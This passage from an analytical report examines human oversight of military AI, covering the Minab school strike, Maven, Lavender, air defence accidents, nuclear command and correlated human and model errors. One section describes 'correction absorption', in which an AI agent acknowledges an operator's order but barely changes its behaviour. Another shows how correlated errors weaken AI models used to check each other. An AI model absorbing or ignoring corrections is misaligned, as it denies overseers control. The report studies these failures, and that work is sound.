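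It is unclear from the reports whether a warning reached anyone who could have stopped the strike. If the analyst's 2019 note was the only warning, the reviewers never had a chance to act on it, and connecting the two databases would have been an obvious remedy. If commanders knew the intelligence was out of date and went ahead anyway, the failure was one of command, and better software would have done much less to prevent it. There may also have been several warnings, some of which reached commanders while others did not.

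### What Maven and the tempo contributed

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Just Security describes this as ten times the number the military could process before Maven. In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing target lists, and people involved in the Pentagon review told the *Los Angeles Times* that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. The figure is a useful warning about scale, but it does not measure how long anyone reviewed a target. It assumes that decisions happen one at a time, although many people can work at once, and it leaves out reviews before the war began. If Albergotti's sources are right about normal practice, planners had selected sites like Minab well in advance and reviewers had a day or two to confirm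 them.

The number of reviewers therefore matters as much as the speed of the software. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that its civilian-harm team went from ten people to one, according to The Intercept (2026). If the team had tried to review all 1,000 targets during the final 48 hours, with each person working 12 hours a day, ten people would have had about 14 minutes per target and one person about 86 seconds. The officials did not know whether such a review would have saved the school, but 14 minutes might well be enough to notice a playground on a recent image, and the team's usual work included mapping where civilians were.

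Besides the staff cuts, the military had decided not to involve the civilian-harm team in planning and operations. Using Maven did not require that decision, and commanders could have used the hours Maven saved to recheck the targets. But the administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise them.

Hitting more targets can also mean more mistakes, even if reviewers check each target as carefully as before. If one entry in 500 were out of date and reviewers missed it, a force that hit 100 targets a day would hit a wrong one about every five days. At 1,000 targets a day, it would hit about two wrong ones a day. These rates are invented, but they show how Maven could have contributed to civilian deaths without making an error itself. A fair assessment would weigh this against any military benefit of the faster campaign, including any lives saved.

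Accounts also differ on what the AI did. Albergotti describes a system that mainly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, in which Anthropic's language model Claude summarises documents. The War on the Rocks article says Maven and Claude helped to generate and prioritise targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. That is correct, but it leaves open how much the software influenced people's choices.

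### The investigation and the changes to Maven

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March 2026, and for months officials have described it as nearly complete. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress contain provisions meant to force its release to a committee or more widely. It is unclear from news coverage up to early December whether the Pentagon has published the report.

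The software has since changed. A person familiar with the matter told the *Los Angeles Times* that Palantir had added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. These functions have already caught some anomalies. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, mentions dozens of adjustments to Maven and new open sources of data on where civilians are. It adds that some defence officials and experts privately think the chance of a repeat is still high.

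These changes make the machine a fallback for people, as the collision avoidance system is for F-16 pilots. Maven's new functions will likewise help most if they use information that the original analysts did not have, and the added open data suggest that some do. Their value is unknown without counts of the bad targets they miss and the good targets they wrongly flag. Personnel who wrongly expected Maven to catch stale intelligence now have more reason to expect this, so they may check less themselves.

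Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, with an exemption for missile defence. This rule might have made no difference in the Minab case, because the old target database was a non-AI source and would have wrongly confirmed that the school was a military site. Requiring recent information from outside the target database would address that error, but it would slow strikes on mobile targets.

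### Lavender

The dispute over Lavender began with an article by Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine* on April 3, 2024. Citing interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the article described Lavender as an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, often checking only that the target was a man, even though the army reportedly knew that about 10% of the names were errors. Keating cites the article as evidence that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp".

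The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its procedures required analysts to examine targets independently.

The two sides therefore disagree about what happened before and after the 20 seconds. A quick final approval could have been reasonable if other analysts had already spent hours on each file, but if those seconds were the only human examination between the software's output and the strike, there was hardly any review. The army's description of its procedures cannot settle this, because people under pressure may not follow them, and anonymous testimony cannot establish how common the practice was.

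Shereshevsky's experiments with Israeli personnel make it less likely that blind trust in the machine generally explains quick approvals. But officers can dislike a system and still approve its output quickly, for instance because their superiors demand more targets. The experiments could not reproduce that pressure.

If the 10% figure is roughly right, the army had much to gain from careful review. The reviewer in the reliability model catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs. For every 1,000 names, this reviewer would remove 60 of the 100 people the system had marked by mistake, but would also reject 18 of the 900 it had marked correctly. Total error would fall from 10% to 5.8%. A check that only confirms that the target is a man cannot catch any of the men the system marked by mistake.

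The 10% refers to names on a list, and the army may not have attacked everyone on it, so the figure does not mean that a tenth of the strikes hit the wrong person. It also does not count bystanders, who could die in a strike on a correctly identified militant. There is no comparable figure for Israeli analysts working without the software, so the 10% cannot show whether Lavender was more or less accurate than they were.

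### What the wartime records leave out

For most individual strikes, the public does not know whether AI played any part. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in March to ask about its use in Iran. Congress may know little more, judging by the title of NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. In that article, Representative Rob Wittman says he is confident that a human is in the loop during strikes. Admiral Cooper has also said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Both statements can be true of the Minab strike even if nobody examined the evidence, because they concern formal authority.

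The record also doesn't show how many recommendations people rejected. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May, Stanley (2026) presented the Iran war as validating the Pentagon's approach of building tools that amplify human judgment. The testimony cited a fourfold increase in users, an eightfold increase in daily AI data consumption, and less time needed to synchronise targeting. These figures show that personnel used the tools heavily and worked faster, but they could be the same whether officers rejected many recommendations or none.

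The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* probably announced the September hearing at which witnesses doubted that human approval secures control. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented Central Command or Palantir, which are more likely to hold the logs. The witnesses could explain why approval might be an empty formality, but they could not count how often it was.

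To find out whether rejections were right, a force has to learn what was at the sites it struck and at those it spared. The US military has been losing the means to do this. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives in a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, and partly completed the other four. The Army then stopped funding a data platform, due to enter use that October, that would have standardised reports of civilian harm. It also stopped funding instructors who trained red teams, and many of the plan's specialists left. Red teams are independent groups that challenge the assumptions in military plans, partly to prevent mistaken target identification.

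The Joint Staff objected to several of the inspector general's conclusions and said that the department still met its legal duties. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence. Hiring delays and poor oversight had held up the plan before the cuts, so the platform might have been late even without them. According to The Intercept (2026), on the day the review became public, the commander of the war in Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of certain strikes.

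Outside groups can count deaths but often struggle to tell what caused a change. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, and it found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. This is a reason to doubt unsupported claims of greater precision. However, the increase could also have resulted from more strikes or looser rules for approving them, and it does not show whether human reviewers made the AI-supported strikes safer.

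Strikes that people correctly refused are the hardest to count, because when an officer removes a building from a target list, the force may never find out who was inside. A mistaken strike may leave wreckage, witnesses and a list of the dead.

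## Comparing command structures to see whether formal authority predicts risk

Most policy on military AI assumes that systems that need a person's approval for each attack are safer than systems that a person can only veto, and that those are safer than systems with neither safeguard. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, observes that most proposals for managing the risks of AI-enabled weapons rely heavily on human control or judgment, although people can exercise control in various ways. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) notes that traditional command models are based on the premise that people exercise authority through separate decisions at identifiable moments. If the safety ranking is right, an official can tell a good deal about how dangerous a system is from its rule on who must approve attacks.

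### What an approval rule changes

If operators give the same answers under both rules, approval and veto lead to different results only when nobody answers in time, because silence stops the attack only under approval. Suppose the operator fails to answer in a share s of cases. As in the reliability model, e is the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, M is the harm from a wrong attack and W is the harm from losing a right one. Switching from veto to approval then reduces expected harm per recommendation by

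s × [e·M − (1 − e)·W]

Approval is therefore safer only if e·M is greater than (1 − e)·W. If a strike on the wrong people is ten times as bad as a lost target, approval is safer only when the machine is wrong in more than one of every 11 recommendations. In air defence, a missile that lands may be ten times as bad as a wasted interceptor, and approval is then safer only when the machine is wrong in more than ten of every 11. If the operator always answers in time, s is zero and the two rules give the same result.

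Real operators may answer differently under the two rules. People who must approve every strike may examine each one more carefully, or they may start approving them by reflex, and only an experiment can show which.

The lower half of the ranking, which places a human veto above no human at all, holds only if vetoes prevent more harm than they cause. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a human in the loop sometimes works less well than none, as in ship self-defence systems that engage faster than a human can. The ranking is most plausible for strikes near civilians and for nuclear launches, where a wrong attack is far worse than a missed one.

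### A comparison that would test the ranking

The cleanest test would take one system in a simulator and randomly assign crews to approval, veto or no human role, with the same scenarios in each group. Operational records are harder to use because forces choose the rule to suit the situation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a battery makes wrong engagements 1% of the time in calm conditions and 10% of the time under heavy attack, whatever the rule. Its commanders use approval for 900 calm engagements and 100 under heavy attack, and veto for 100 calm engagements and 900 under heavy attack. There would be 19 errors under approval and 91 under veto, so approval would look almost five times as safe even though the choice of rule made no difference.

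A test should also measure the other factors that might predict errors better than the rule does.

| Rival predictor | What to record | Result that would favour it over formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds from the alert to the last moment when an order can take effect | Errors rise as time shrinks, by the same amount under every rule |
| Workload | Targets and other tasks per operator | Veto crews with one task beat approval crews with four |
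| Independent information | Whether operators can see a source that the machine does not use | Adding such a source cuts errors more than changing the rule |
| Machine error rate | Wrong outputs among those that people review | Errors follow the machine's accuracy and barely change with the rule |
| Training | Practice at doing the task by hand and at handling faults | Well-trained crews do equally well under approval and veto |

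Researchers could predict errors from these five factors, then add the authority rule and test whether the predictions improve on engagements set aside for that purpose. But an approval rule can itself give people more time to decide, because the machine waits for an answer. An analysis that holds time constant would leave that benefit out of the rule's estimated effect, which is another reason to prefer random assignment.

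Kahn argues instead that the most important dangers come from friction between people and machines, chiefly automation bias. If so, display design and crew habits should matter more than the rule.

### Air defence operators kept their role and lost control

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems from around the world. Eleven are short-range weapons that serve as a last line of defence, 11 defend wider areas and six intercept ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts distinguish five levels of human control. At the highest level, people deliberate about a specific target before attacking. At the next three levels, in descending order, they choose from a list of targets that a program suggests, approve a target the program has selected, or have a limited time to veto it. At the lowest level, the program attacks without human involvement.

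Bode and Watts argue that the operator's formal role has often stayed the same while real control has shrunk. As armed forces gradually automated air defence, operators went from working the weapon to watching it. In automatic mode, several short-range systems can reportedly detect and engage a target in about six seconds. Bode and Watts say that at such speeds, a requirement for approval becomes a time-limited veto in practice.

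They also show how hard it is to classify a system by authority. They quote three descriptions of Patriot: as "nearly autonomous" apart from the final launch decision, as a human-supervised autonomous weapon, and as able to apply lethal force with little or no direct human oversight. Researchers who relied on these descriptions could place the same weapon in three different groups.

The catalogue cannot show that the loss of control caused more accidents. Much of it comes from manufacturers' publicity and press reports, and it cannot record the rules crews follow in practice. Crews may seldom use a system's automatic mode, for example. Bode and Watts also studied human decisions in detail only for systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft, so they have no accident rates for different levels of control. They make a good case that an operator's formal role poorly describes what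 the operator can do, but they do not show which command structure is most dangerous.

Three American warships in the Persian Gulf offer a small comparison in which formal authority was the same. In May 1987, the captain of USS Stark decided not to engage an Iraqi jet his ship had observed for an hour, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The United States then gave its captains more latitude to fire. When USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, the nearby frigate USS Sides had the same radar data through a link between the ships, but its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

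Each captain had the authority to fire or hold fire, so authority cannot explain why they chose differently. Looser rules may have made the Vincennes more likely to fire than the Stark, but they cannot explain the difference between the Vincennes and the Sides. The Vincennes was in a gun battle at the time and had the new, complex Aegis combat system, which the Sides lacked. Three ships are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

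A rule requiring approval also does little if the weapon can fire without it. In January 2020, an Iranian crew with a Tor missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the operator's message failed to reach the command centre and that the operator then fired without the required permission. This accident would count as one under an approval system if a study classified systems by their rules, but not if it classified them by whether the launcher could fire without approval.

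### Decisions made years before the launch

Some of the people who most influence an engagement may be far from it. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that Patriot's criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. Whoever chose such broad criteria made it more likely that a friendly jet would match them. Nobody in the battery had approved that choice, and the lieutenant who made the final decision was 22 and had just finished training.

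*Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) argues that armed forces have to build in human agency from before development until the review after use, not only at the end of the targeting process. In notes for a United Nations meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) describes "nominal human control", in which people appear to perform important functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. Bode recommends that users be able to check the system's outputs against other data, challenge those outputs, and contact the people responsible for earlier stages.

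Cross-checking is easy to test because an exercise can give a second source to some crews and not others. The broader life-cycle view is harder to prove wrong, because after almost any accident an investigator can find an early decision that looks bad in hindsight. To test it, researchers would have to score systems before anything went wrong, for example by the share of known faults that developers had disclosed to operators, and then see whether the scores predicted errors better than the authority rule did.

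### When the junior pilot is the check

Airline cockpits provide some of the best evidence that authority matters. One pilot flies while the other monitors and is expected to speak up about mistakes. A 1994 NTSB study examined 37 major accidents at US airlines between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. According to the figures usually quoted from it, the captain was flying in about 30 of them (81%), with a more junior officer monitoring.

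How to interpret this depends on how often captains fly. Pilots commonly take turns, so the usual assumption is that captains fly 50% of flights. On that assumption, the accident rate per flight was about 4.3 times as high when the captain flew. But that figure is based on custom, not a count of flights, and captains may take over more often in bad weather, when accidents are more likely anyway. If captains flew 60% of flights in comparable conditions, the ratio would be about 2.9, and at 70% it would be about 1.8. The effect would disappear only if captains flew about 81% of such flights, which seems unlikely.

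The difference is more likely to come from junior pilots being slower to notice a captain's mistakes, or more reluctant to challenge them, than from captains flying worse, because captains usually have more experience. The monitoring pilot had the same duty whoever was flying, but a captain who saw a mistake could take the controls. Since higher rank usually comes with more experience, we cannot tell from the figures how much of the difference is due to rank alone.

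An officer who reviews a machine's recommendation formally outranks the machine, like a captain monitoring a first officer. But if the recommendation arrives on a target list that a general has already endorsed, the reviewer is closer to a first officer monitoring a captain. Researchers could show officers the same faulty recommendation with and without a superior's endorsement and compare how often they reject it.

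### Nuclear weapons: always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Peter Feaver described nuclear command as an "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off otherwise, but measures that help with one often hinder the other. A lock that opens only with a code from the president guards against a rogue officer, but it may also prevent retaliation if an enemy kills the president first. Requirements for human approval mostly serve the "never" goal, so a ranking of command structures based on them leaves out the risk that a legitimate order fails.

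The United States has handled this dilemma partly by delegating authority. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if the country was under attack and they could not reach the president. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations kept versions of this arrangement. The United States also fitted coded locks to many of its weapons, but its missile submarines had no equivalent until the 1990s. Submarine crews had no authority to launch on their own initiative, but they could physically have done so if enough officers had cooperated.

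No unauthorised launch followed, but this is weak evidence that delegation was safe. Thirty years without one are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to almost 10% a year.

The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. According to most accounts, which Horowitz (2026) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Perimeter would notify the General Staff if it detected an attack and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack. Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

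Perimeter is hard to place in the ranking. The General Staff could apparently stop the process by responding, which amounts to a veto, but local commanders still had to carry out the launch. The American system for sending launch orders needed a person to start it but then delivered them automatically. Some have also argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to find out whether a warning was real. If so, weaker human authority after an attack may have given leaders more time to use their judgment before one.

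### Fear of a first strike as a rival explanation

Horowitz proposes that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is that its forces could survive a first strike and retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. This predictor does not depend on who approves a launch. Horowitz and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019, and Feaver had earlier linked delegation to a state's fear of sudden attack.

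The United States and Russia fit the pattern loosely. In 2016, the head of the US Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile command said the new B-21 bomber would carry a crew and stressed the value of having one for nuclear missions. In 2018, President Vladimir Putin described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, now known as Poseidon, although its existence and progress remain in dispute. Horowitz expects states that feel highly vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting.

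But two countries differ in many ways. Horowitz notes that Russia also sees itself as weaker in conventional forces, and that autocratic leaders may want machines because they distrust their own soldiers. The pace of technical progress matters too, since Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm leads to deployment before the algorithms are reliable. Horowitz says we don't yet have enough evidence to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability.

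If Horowitz is right, a simple comparison between countries would exaggerate the benefit of human approval. A state that expects its submarines to survive an attack can require approval at every step and wait for a warning to be confirmed, while one that fears losing everything in the first half hour may hand authority to machines or local commanders and also keep its missiles ready to launch at once. Human approval would then be correlated with lower risk even if it did nothing to reduce it.

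Testing this requires a measure of confidence that does not depend on how much a state has automated, or the argument becomes circular. Researchers could use the share of warheads on submarines at sea and the minutes of warning a state can expect, then look for periods when these changed but the rules on authority did not. Comparing the rules themselves would reveal little, because the United States, Britain, France and China have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons.

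### Teams that a machine leads

The ranking assumes that a person directs the machine or at least supervises it. Paul Scharre, a researcher on autonomous weapons, popularised the term "centaur" for such human-led teams, after the mythical creature with a human head and a horse's body. One of his examples is a gun system that can shoot down rockets and mortar shells by itself. To protect friendly forces, doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement.

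Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predict that AI will direct people in many future teams. They call these minotaur teams, after the creature with a bull's head and a human body. Their civilian examples are Amazon warehouses, where software tells workers what to collect and from where, and lorry drivers who follow routes chosen by an algorithm. They argue that software is already better at planning and identifying targets than robots are at crossing mud, clearing buildings or loading weapons. They also think that, as battles speed up, giving AI some command functions will help prevent friendly fire and keep more soldiers alive.

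That last claim contradicts the usual ranking, but it is a forecast based on civilian analogies and an argument about technology. To test it, an armed force could run the same exercise with units that take orders from human staff who use software and with units that take orders from the software itself (minotaur teams), then count friendly fire, civilian harm and missed targets in each. It should also plant some bad orders, because soldiers in a minotaur team are still a human fallback: they don't command, but they can refuse. People working with AI can do worse than the AI alone, so the exercise should also include software acting alone where feasible.

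A team may also be formally organized as a centaur, with the human directing the machine, but work as a minotaur, with the machine directing the human. Researchers could test for this by changing the software's ranking of targets in some scenarios and the commander's guidance in others, then comparing how much each change affects the team's actions.

### Orders that an AI agent accepts but does not carry out

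Even a person with full authority may fail to change what an AI agent does. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) describes "correction absorption", in which an agent that plans in several steps formally accepts a correction but fits it into its existing plan, so its behaviour hardly changes. A record of orders given and acknowledged would then wrongly suggest that the fallback had worked.

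Sahoo proposes to measure this by dividing the change in behaviour a correction produces by the change the operator intended. A result of 1 means the correction took full effect, and a result near 0 means the agent absorbed it with almost no change in behaviour. To pass certification, a system would need at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones.

The illustration is an invented mission with eight surveillance drones. An enemy feeds them false data about a target, and the commander orders them to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, which gives it a score of 0.4. Sahoo's dashboard divides that score by the required 0.6 to get 0.67, but the alert sounds only below 0.6. The measure designed to detect absorbed corrections would therefore raise no alert about a drone that had ignored most of an order. In the scenario,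 the restrictions are triggered by a separate measure of how far the drones' beliefs differ from the operator's.

That threshold is easy to change, but defining what the operator intended is harder. "Disregard the target" could mean moving every sensor away or merely not attacking. Sahoo also suggests occasionally sending agents small, harmless corrections to check that they respond. An agent might follow all of these and still resist a correction that conflicts with its main goal.

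The proposal needs data from exercises in which operators write down the effect they want before issuing each correction, including corrections that would force the agent to abandon its plan. Researchers could then compare the agents with simpler automation and with human subordinates, who also sometimes acknowledge an order but change little about what they are doing.

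## Measuring whether people and machines fail together

A person with full authority, enough time and obedient software can still approve a wrong action if whatever misled the machine misled the person too. In a command post this can happen in at least five ways:

- *Shared data.* An officer checks the software's answer against the same sensor or database that produced it, as anyone checking the Minab school against the old target list would have done.
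- *A display that hides contrary evidence.* Officers exposed the false nuclear warnings of 1979 and 1980 by looking past their screens to the sensors.
- *Advice that arrives too early.* An officer who reads a recommendation before forming a view may look mainly for reasons to agree with it.
- *Similar models.* A headquarters uses one AI tool to check another, and both make the same mistake because their developers trained them in much the same way.
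- *One outage.* A cyberattack or power cut stops the software and also the telephones, maps and files that staff need to work by hand.

These causes need different remedies, since a second sensor doesn't help in a power cut. But for each of the first four, the data would show the person and the machine being wrong together more often than expected by chance.

### Twenty-seven programs for one anti-missile task

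Some engineers hoped to make software safe by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. If the teams made different mistakes, the majority would almost always be right. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this idea with a simple anti-missile system. Twenty-seven students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million cases.

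Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Based on their individual failure rates, about 126 such cases would be expected if the failures were independent. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from California failed on all of them.

Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer works with limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. An analyst and an image classifier might likewise both misjudge a half-hidden vehicle, even though neither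 has influenced the other.

Adding a second program still helped. By the published counts, the average program failed about 700 times in a million, while the average pair failed together about 13 times. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together only about 0.36 times in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated joint failures by a factor of 36. A program counted as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, not only the launch decision, so not all of these failures would have defeated a vote.

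Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately. The programs were short, roughly 300 to 1,000 lines, which is a fair reason for caution about the results. The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

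### Counting common causes in plant records

Nuclear engineers estimate joint failures from operating records. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* (CCF stands for common-cause failure), analysts search the event and equipment reports that plants file, and use the most recent 15 years. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, give the basic formula. In a group of m redundant components, let n_k be the number of failure events that disabled exactly k of them. Then

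α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

When motor-driven pumps fail to start, roughly one failure event in 93 disables two pumps (α_2 is about 0.011). Among events with an environmental cause, such as heat or debris, one in 29 does (α_2 is 0.035).

The method works because plants also report failures of a single pump, which make up most of the denominator. A military equivalent would need records of machine errors that people caught, human errors that the machine did not make, and errors that both made, but accident files contain mostly the last kind.

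The estimate also becomes harder as plants reduce the number of common-cause events. American plants recorded about 33 a year in 1997–2001 and about three a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues warn that there may soon be too few for useful estimates.

When a single fault in a digital control system can disable several pieces of equipment at once, they recommend that engineers map the connection explicitly instead of estimating a rate. The outage that stops both the targeting software and the radios is this kind of fault. A headquarters can find it without accident statistics by listing everything its manual procedure relies on and checking which items the software also relies on.

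### How far human and AI errors overlap

An AI adviser helps most when it is right where the person is wrong. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone who does not know how good an AI system is can still be sure of gaining from it. If the person's errors and the system's are uncorrelated, or tend to go in opposite directions, it is enough that the system's estimates have some minimum relation to the truth. If the errors go in the same direction, the gain is certain only when

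γ < δ × v

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. For an expert whose estimates are 20% noise, δ must be more than five times γ, and the required ratio is higher for experts whose estimates are less noisy.

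Byun and Wilder then compared GPT-5's forecasts with people's. On general forecasting questions, the AI's errors and people's errors had a correlation of 0.96, and once the human forecasts were well calibrated, adding the AI's brought no improvement. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and combining the forecasts reduced squared error by about 3%. They also tried prompting the model to think differently from people, but only one of 12 attempts made the correlation negative.

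The 0.96 probably exaggerates how similarly the people and the model reasoned. Two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance make the same error whatever happens, even if they used different information. Unpredictable events therefore produce correlated errors by themselves. The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models and compared it with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

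Still, overlap between human and AI errors seems to reduce the benefit of AI advice in practice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people gained less from AI help in the one task where the AI's errors correlated much more strongly with their own.

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

Some of the overlap in errors arises only when people see the machine's answer before judging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. A supposed AI system also assessed the three cases and got one wrong. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. In the other two cases, where the system was right, seeing its assessment first helped. Only 35% of those who judged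 first got both cases right, compared with 63% of those who had seen the assessment.

The protection did not last once the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43% then gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group. Asking officers to answer first may therefore achieve little if they can quietly revise their answer later. It would be better to record the first answer and treat any disagreement with the machine as a reason to find more evidence.

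Experts show a similar but smaller effect. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays. The table covers the findings with the most reliable reference answers.

| When the radiologist saw the AI's flags | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 96% | 62% |
| After a provisional diagnosis | 94% | 66% |

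If all errors do equal harm, these figures suggest that showing the flags immediately is better unless the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. But the differences are small and could be due to chance. The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed, so they stayed independent but lost most of the benefit of a second opinion.

In a larger trial with 70 American doctors, whether they saw an AI diagnosis before or after giving their own made little difference to overall scores. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, report that doctors averaged 85% when they saw the AI diagnosis first, 82% when they saw it second, and 75% without AI. But doctors who saw it first scored nine percentage points higher on choosing the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second.

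In the trial, the doctors' answers also influenced the software. It was supposed to analyse each case independently, but when the doctor went first, it received the doctor's answer along with the case. In a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A command system that receives an officer's assessment before giving its own may likewise repeat the officer's mistake and appear to confirm it. To keep the two judgments separate, a headquarters would have to record both before the officer or the system received the other's.

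Time pressure makes this harder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and they moved further under time pressure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrest and concluded that having people judge before they see the AI's prediction can improve their reliance on AI without necessarily helping them tell when the AI is more likely to be right.

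At the extreme, the person contributes no information. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) proves that if a person takes an algorithm's ranking of options as the truth and then chooses from its shortlist, the pair is always less accurate than the algorithm alone, because the person adds their own mistakes and nothing that offsets them.

### A second model to check the first

If officers are too busy to check every recommendation, a second AI model could check them and call in an officer when the two models disagree. How well this works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

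Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

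More recent models also tend to make errors on the same cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, were right 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models.

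These figures allow a rough calculation of what a second model adds. Suppose the first model makes 1,000 choices between two options and gets 80 wrong.

| Second model | Errors it disagrees with, out of 80 | Correct answers it disagrees with, out of 920 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 74 | 74 |
| Another leading model, correlation 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| Smaller open-weight model, correlation 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

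With another leading model, the officer has to look at only 64 cases, and half of them are real errors. But both models agree on the other 48 errors, so those aren't flagged. When the two models agree, the officer should therefore expect them to be wrong about 5% of the time, compared with less than 1% if their errors were independent. The smaller model exposes more errors but also raises 304 false alarms. This check may be worthwhile for a strike plan with hours to spare, but it would be useless in air defence.

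Adding more models helps little because their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A standard formula converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With r = 0.39, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes.

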